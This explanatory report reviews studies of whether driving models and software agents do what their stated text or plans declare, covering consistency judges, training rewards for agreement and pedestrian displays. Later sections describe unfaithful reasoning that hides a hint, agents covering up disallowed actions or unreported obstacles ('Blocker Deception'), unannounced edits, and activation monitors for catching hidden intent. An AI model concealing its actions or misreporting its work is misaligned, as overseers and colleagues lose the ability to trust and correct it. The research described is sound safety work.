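For *Drive the Thoughts*, researchers at the University of Virginia ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. They judged by hand whether each of 150 texts was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave reasons that supported it. A third failed, and most of these made a claim the camera images did not support, such as placing a car directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

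The texts were most reliable about routine driving. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. The yielding sample is small, but yielding is what a pedestrian most needs to know about.

For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path did not carry out the manoeuvre in the text. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). A vehicle can therefore use a mismatch as a warning, even if it has no display.

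But a path can match its text and still be dangerous. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five did what their texts described. An accurate announcement of an unsafe manoeuvre may help someone at the kerb, who can stay there, but is little use to someone already in the road.

### Why a curve can look like a lane change

An automatic check has to compare a sentence with a list of positions. The simplest version in the Virginia study looked up phrases in a dictionary and matched them with actions computed from the path. It caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches. A better version gave the text and the positions to a second AI model, which scored how well they matched.

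As in the KAIST team's test of stated directions, the car's positions alone can mislead when the road bends. They show how far the car moves from a straight line in its starting direction, so following a curve can look like changing lanes.

In one scene, Alpamayo's stated plan was to move left to avoid a trash bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line. Measured from that line, the car appears to do the opposite of what was stated.

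To make this measurement, the researchers took the possible routes from a detailed map and chose the one that fitted the path best:

best route = the route with the smallest sum of e²

Here e is the distance between a point on the path and the centre of the route. The second model received these distances along with the original positions.

The researchers scored each check with F1, which combines missed mismatches and false alarms:

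F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers tried four models as judges and measured each one's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of mismatches caught). The scores were between 0.56 and 0.62 with positions alone and between 0.65 and 0.82 with lane measurements. With lane measurements, the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms, compared with 18 caught and 15 false alarms without them. The researchers also adapted the judges' instructions to the new measurements, which may account for some of the gain.

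The judges still had no information about where other road users were, so they sometimes rejected a correct statement about keeping distance from the car in front. For the same reason, they could confirm that a car would slow down but not that it would stop before a crossing or for a particular pedestrian.

### How strict and how fast a check should be

The check's strictness depends on how low the judge's score must be to raise an alarm. The table shows what would happen to the 100 reliable texts if a display showed only the statements that passed, using counts calculated from the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

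| When the check blocks a statement | False statements blocked (of 26) | True statements blocked (of 74) | False statements among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 26 of 100 |
| Only for a clear contradiction | 7 | 1 | 19 of 92 |
| At the study's usual setting | 21 | 4 | 5 of 75 |
| Also when the match is uncertain | 25 | 17 | 1 of 58 |

The Virginia team suggests raising an alarm only for clear contradictions if the response is drastic, such as an emergency manoeuvre. A display can be more cautious, because a missing yielding signal is less dangerous than a false one. Blocking uncertain statements therefore seems better for a display, even though it would hide nearly a quarter of the true ones.

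These figures are optimistic for a real car. They leave out the unreliable texts, which the researchers identified by hand, and one person labelled most of the pairs.

The time needed for checking is a bigger obstacle. Alpamayo can produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the more accurate judges, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. A car travelling at 48 km/h covers 50 metres in that time, so a display that waited for the result would lose most of the benefit of an early signal. If the display lit up without waiting, a pedestrian might already be in the road when the plan failed the check.

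A judge that chose a score without writing out any reasoning took only about 0.1 seconds. It caught 23 of the 26 mismatches but also flagged 22 of the 74 true statements. That may be acceptable for a display, for the reason just given.

Checking several plans in a row could also help. The researchers found that waiting for two consecutive alarms made false alarms rarer but lowered recall of mismatches from 0.88 to 0.60. A display needs the opposite rule, lighting up only after several consecutive plans have passed, but the researchers did not test this.

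### Rewarding agreement during training

A driving model whose statements rarely contradict its actions would have less need for a check that the two match. One way to train such a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene and learns to favour those that score highest.

*Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a reward for agreement between a driving model's text and the path it plans. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as braking gently or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The output scores 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Text that the program cannot interpret also scores 0, so the model cannot earn the reward by being too vague to check.

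They tested this on a small version of the model, adding one reward at a time:

| Rewards | Quality of text (0–5) | Agreement of text and path (0–1) | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Text quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Text quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the text made it more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Rewarding agreement between the text and the car's action corrected this, but close encounters became much rarer only when the researchers also penalised unsafe paths.

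*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward on a model that states a short decision, such as slowing down and turning right, before it generates a path. Before reinforcement learning, the decision and the path agreed 91.3% of the time. Rewarding only the quality of the path reduced this to 88.5%, and adding a reward for agreement raised it to 98.8%. The quality of the driving hardly changed.

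Zheng and colleagues give their model separate rewards for its decision and its path. The agreement reward applies only to the path, so the model cannot earn it by changing its decision to fit the path. However, they measured agreement with the same rules they had used as the reward, and a model can learn to satisfy such rules without its path matching the text as a person would understand it. In the Virginia study, a dictionary check intended to reproduce Nvidia's rules missed 17 of 26 mismatches, though Nvidia's own rules may work better.

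### Better driving without better text

Without a reward for agreement between text and path, reinforcement learning may improve a model's path without improving its text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

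Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between text and path is necessary but not sufficient. A model might write that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, and then change lanes. If it would have changed lanes without the tree, the text describes the action correctly but gives the wrong cause. The cause may not matter to a pedestrian in that scene, but a model that acts for some other reason may behave differently in the next scene while giving the same explanation.

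The researchers therefore trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene and supports the stated reason, whether the reason supports the decision, and whether the path fits both. They then used the results of these checks as a reward for a driving model of their own.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, every step was consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for its path. The decision and the path agreed in 83% of cases, compared with 74% for that version, but the path was about 4% less accurate.

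Even rewarding the path alone raised agreement between decision and path in this model, from 60% to 74%, whereas it lowered agreement in Zheng and colleagues' model. This may be because their model started at 91%, which left much less room for improvement.

Rare situations remained difficult for both models. The researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and checked whether each model's text identified the hazard and its path accounted for it. Their model succeeded in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, apparently five scenes and three. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, which would have endangered somebody who had read that text on a display.

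### Making the statement a commitment

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) built a model whose path depends directly on what it states. The model first decides whether to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. It also sets a target, which is a stopping distance if it decides to stop and a speed otherwise. The part of the model that generates the path receives the decision and target as numbers.

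A driving model that is given the commitment can still learn to ignore it, because each recorded scene has only one path and the model can learn to reproduce that path from the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore created alternatives for each scene by keeping the route and changing the speed, then removed those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The model then had to produce different paths for the same images, and only the commitment indicated which one was correct.

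A fixed rule derives the decision from the path, which covers the next three seconds. The path counts as stopping if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, it counts as slowing down or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed if not.

When the researchers forced the model to adopt a different decision, its path followed that decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive, the earlier model on which they based their design. Training without the alternative paths raised the share of statements that contradicted the plan from 2% to 25%. The commitments did not make the driving worse.

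A pedestrian, though, needs to know what the car will actually do, not just what it plans at one instant. The researchers measured both on the same ten simulated routes, which they also drove with SimLingo, another earlier model:

| Model | Statement differs from the plan | Statement differs from what the car then does |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

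Commit2Drive almost always planned what it stated, but in about half the cases the car then did something else. The model makes a new plan at every step, so it can state "stop" and plan to stop, then state and plan "keep speed" a moment later, and the car never stops. Some mismatches would hardly matter to a pedestrian, such as keeping speed instead of accelerating. But even when the researchers only distinguished stopping or slowing down from keeping speed or accelerating, the statement was wrong 39.8% of the time.

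SimLingo's statements often contradicted its plans but matched what the car did much better. The plans often differed from the car's later movement, so statements that matched them more closely would not necessarily have been more useful. A display needs a commitment that lasts several seconds, but Commit2Drive's lasts only until the next plan.

### What a display should do when the check fails

A display could take its announcement from the planned path instead of the model's text. A rule like the one in Commit2Drive could derive "stopping" from the path, so the announcement would always match the current plan. This is similar to how a display would work in a vehicle with a fixed planner. The display would no longer include the model's explanation, but pedestrians rarely need it, and the text could still be used to check the path. The plan could still change, so the display should wait until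 several consecutive plans agree.

If the text and the path disagree before the display lights up, the safest response is to withhold the yielding signal, since people who expect one will probably wait if they don't see it. The vehicle should also treat the disagreement as a possible fault in its driving and be ready to slow down, because many of the mismatched paths in the Virginia study were unsafe.

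If the signal is already on, the car should cancel it and still stop if it can, in case somebody has stepped out. Commit2Drive has a mechanism that could do this. A separate safety rule can replace the model's decision with "stop", for example when a collision is imminent, and the same model, without retraining, then generates a path to match. On the ten test routes, adding rules for red lights and imminent collisions lowered the driving score slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

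Some commitments are safer to break than others. A car that has announced it will keep its speed should still brake if a child runs out, and breaking that commitment harms nobody at the kerb. A car that has announced it is yielding should drive on only if it cannot stop or if stopping would be more dangerous. It should then sound its horn, because people would too easily miss the display going dark.

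## Whether software agents carry out the plans they declare

In many software agents, the declared plan can influence the next action but does not control it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents do what they listed.

### Steps in the declared order

The study, led by ADIA Lab in Abu Dhabi, used three models and four sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, agents do household chores in a simulated home, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In Mind2Web and WebArena, they use websites, and in SWE-bench Verified, they try to fix reported bugs in real software. Each agent wrote a plan, then repeatedly chose an action and looked at the result.

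A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. A run passed only if every step the program could score had a matching action, in the declared order. Extra actions in between did not count against the run.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

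The range of 22% to 45% in the paper's abstract leaves out WebArena and Gemma-4's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper's table doesn't support Oota and colleagues' explanation that rates were higher on WebArena because plans were short. WebArena plans averaged five to seven steps, about as many as plans for the other tasks. Among plans of four or five steps, 59% to 69% passed on WebArena, compared with 13% to 50% on the other tasks.

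Longer plans had much lower pass rates. The table below gives DeepSeek-V4's pass rates on Mind2Web, the largest set of tasks. For comparison, the last column gives the pass rates of a hypothetical agent that has an 81% chance of carrying out each step at its planned position, independently of the other steps.

| Steps in the plan | Runs that passed | With an 81% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 73% | 53–81% |
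| 4–5 | 39% | 35–43% |
| 6–7 | 31% | 23–28% |
| 8–10 | 10% | 12–19% |
| More than 10 | 6% | Below 10% |

The two columns are similar, so most of this fall could occur even if the agent were as reliable on each step of a long plan as on each step of a short one. A colleague who needs to know only the next step can therefore rely on the plan more than the 6% suggests.

This explanation doesn't fit every case. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 succeeded with 92% of its shortest plans, 50% of those with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. The longer plans may have been for harder chores, and the researchers also stopped each run after 24 actions.

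### When a departure is reasonable

People often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. They would have agreed on about 55 by chance, given how often each answered yes. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, so the pass rates are rough estimates.

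The check was also stricter than some of the plans. Before writing a plan, the model had to declare how it would organise its work. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 usually chose "sequential", which the instructions defined as working one step at a time and revising the remaining steps if necessary. But the program compared the model's actions with its original list of steps, so an agent that found the mug in a different place and changed its plan could fail the check even though it had worked the way it declared.

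An agent may be right to change its plan, but if it doesn't also update the list of steps it declared, it can mislead a colleague who has arranged their own work around that list.

In another respect, the check was too lenient for this purpose, because it ignored extra actions. An agent could carry out every step in order, also rewrite somebody else's paragraph, and still pass. Colleagues would probably mind the unannounced edit more than a skipped step.

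### Making the plan control the actions

Oota and colleagues also tested programs that enforce a plan's structure. The simplest gives the model a fixed list of steps, one at a time, and allows no changes. A sequential version lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical version splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. A search version tries several complete plans and keeps the best result.

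With the first three, the program makes the steps start in the right order, so the researchers did not measure this. The agent may still not finish them. With a fixed list, DeepSeek-V4 completed its whole plan in 59% of the ALFWorld tasks but only 1% of the SWE-bench tasks, where it completed an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 steps. The sequential version completed every step on both benchmarks, but only because the count used the revised plan.

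The next table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at the task itself.

| Tasks | Plan not enforced | Fixed list enforced | Best of the four programs | Program chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) | 72% |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) | 42% |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 58% (search) | 46% |

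The abstract highlights a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, which came from using the search program for every task. This gave the agent about three attempts, each from a fresh start. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, because an agent without a plan succeeded only 53% of the time when given three attempts and judged in the same way. Still, search would be awkward in a shared document, because the agent would have to work on copies and colleagues could not know which plan it would keep until it had tried them all.

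The hierarchical program reached 84% on ALFWorld with a single attempt, but it also broke the work into smaller pieces and called the model more often. The fixed list comes closest to testing enforcement alone. It helped somewhat on ALFWorld, made little difference on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and reduced success on WebArena by ten percentage points. A team that wants an agent's plan to be a reliable guide to its actions may therefore have to accept that the agent sometimes fails where a more flexible one would succeed. The sequential program reduces this trade-off if it publishes every revision.

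### What a coding agent skipped and added

Another large study tested whether agents follow plans that developers give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs, with four models that are now fairly old. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives. They removed it, left out a phase, added more testing or a summary, changed the order of the phases, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

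They scored each run for three things, and combined the scores:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at all, and order is the share it first reached in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. In one of the paper's examples, the agent found the code, patched it and stopped. It scored 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a compliance score of about 0.63.

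The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out the phases in order but often added runs of the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no steps, but it left phases out or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and follow the plan more closely when it was hard. When the researchers changed the plan to put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

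These habits seem to come largely from training, because the models followed parts of the standard plan even when they received no plan. A colleague might therefore predict an agent better from its past runs than from the plan it displays. The habits also varied with the tasks, and average compliance was 13% lower on a small set of harder problems.

Following the plan was often associated with success, but the association was statistically significant for only two of the four models. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but each also fixed a few that it consistently failed to fix with the plan, 31 in total. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to satisfy it. They conclude that following the plan strictly is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

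Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, but it improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three. Reminders add little overhead and seem worth using, but they won't make an announced plan reliable. They could also make it harder for an agent to abandon a plan that no longer suits the task.

### What the visible text leaves out

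Some agents show their reasoning as well as their plan, and the reasoning might reveal that the plan is about to change. Researchers test whether this reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

When Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, which mentioned the hint at rates from about 40% to 90%, so the gap varies greatly between models. These rates are also uncertain, because Young had earlier found that three ways of scoring the same answers gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

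What people learn also depends on which part of the output they read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, the reasoning they write before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. Software often shows people only the answer or a summary. Even the thinking text may not affect the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

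*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. Another reason not to treat these percentages as error rates for declared plans is that the test checks whether a model gives the real cause of its answer, while a colleague mainly needs to know what the agent will do. An agent could hide why it chose to edit a paragraph and still announce the edit correctly.

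An agent misleads people more directly when it leaves out facts about the work itself. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception"; a blocker is an obstacle that stops work. If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, its colleagues have no reason to suspect that the plan has changed.

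### Reading intentions from internal activity

Monitors can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

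One tool for this, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It averages many measurements of how small changes in the activations affect what comes later, but some measurements are very noisy and distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into groups, fitted the lens to each group separately and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

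Turning such readings into an intent display would be difficult, because when the concept "delete" appears in a reading, the agent may be about to delete something or may have just decided against it. For now, such a monitor is more useful for alerting the company that runs the agent than for telling a co-author which paragraph will change.

### A plan that changes at step three

Suppose an agent and several people are working on a shared sales report, and the agent posts this plan:

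1. Read the regional sales files.
2. Add a new table to section 4.
3. Check its totals against the finance spreadsheet.
4. Update the summary in section 1.
5. Delete the old table from section 4.

A colleague reads the agent's plan, which doesn't mention section 2, and starts rewriting that section. At step three, the agent finds the finance spreadsheet locked. It decides to trust the regional files, notices that section 2 gives a different total, and starts to correct it.

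If the agent makes the correction without announcing it and then carries out steps four and five, it has skipped one step and added another. The ADIA Lab check would fail the run for the skipped step. If each step counts as a phase, the formula from *From Plan to Action* would give the run 0.8 for coverage, 0.8 for order and 0.83 for fidelity, or about 0.81 overall. Neither result shows that the agent has overwritten a colleague's work and is about to delete the old table without having checked the new one.

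An updated display would have to give three pieces of information:

- **What the agent did not do:** "Totals not checked because the finance spreadsheet is locked." Without this, colleagues will assume that the new table is correct.
- **What it will do next, and where:** "Next: change the sales total in the second paragraph of section 2." A vaguer message, such as "resolving inconsistencies", would not tell the colleague to finish or move their edit.
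- **What happens to the remaining steps:** "Summary update and deletion of the old table on hold until somebody checks the totals." Otherwise, people can't tell which parts of the first plan still apply.

The message has to appear after the agent chooses the new action and before it changes section 2, early enough for the colleague to respond. The agent can usually wait, since a check lasting several seconds is a minor delay in editing a document, though it would be too slow for a car approaching a crossing. The old plan should also stay visible with the changes marked, because some people will have read only the first version.

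The agent's software should announce the change itself, since the model may fail to mention the locked file. Before running each action, the software can compare it with the current step. An edit to section 2 isn't in the plan, so the software can hold it and post the exact edit, taken from the command that will change the document. The model still has to give the reason, but the colleague can protect their paragraph without knowing it.
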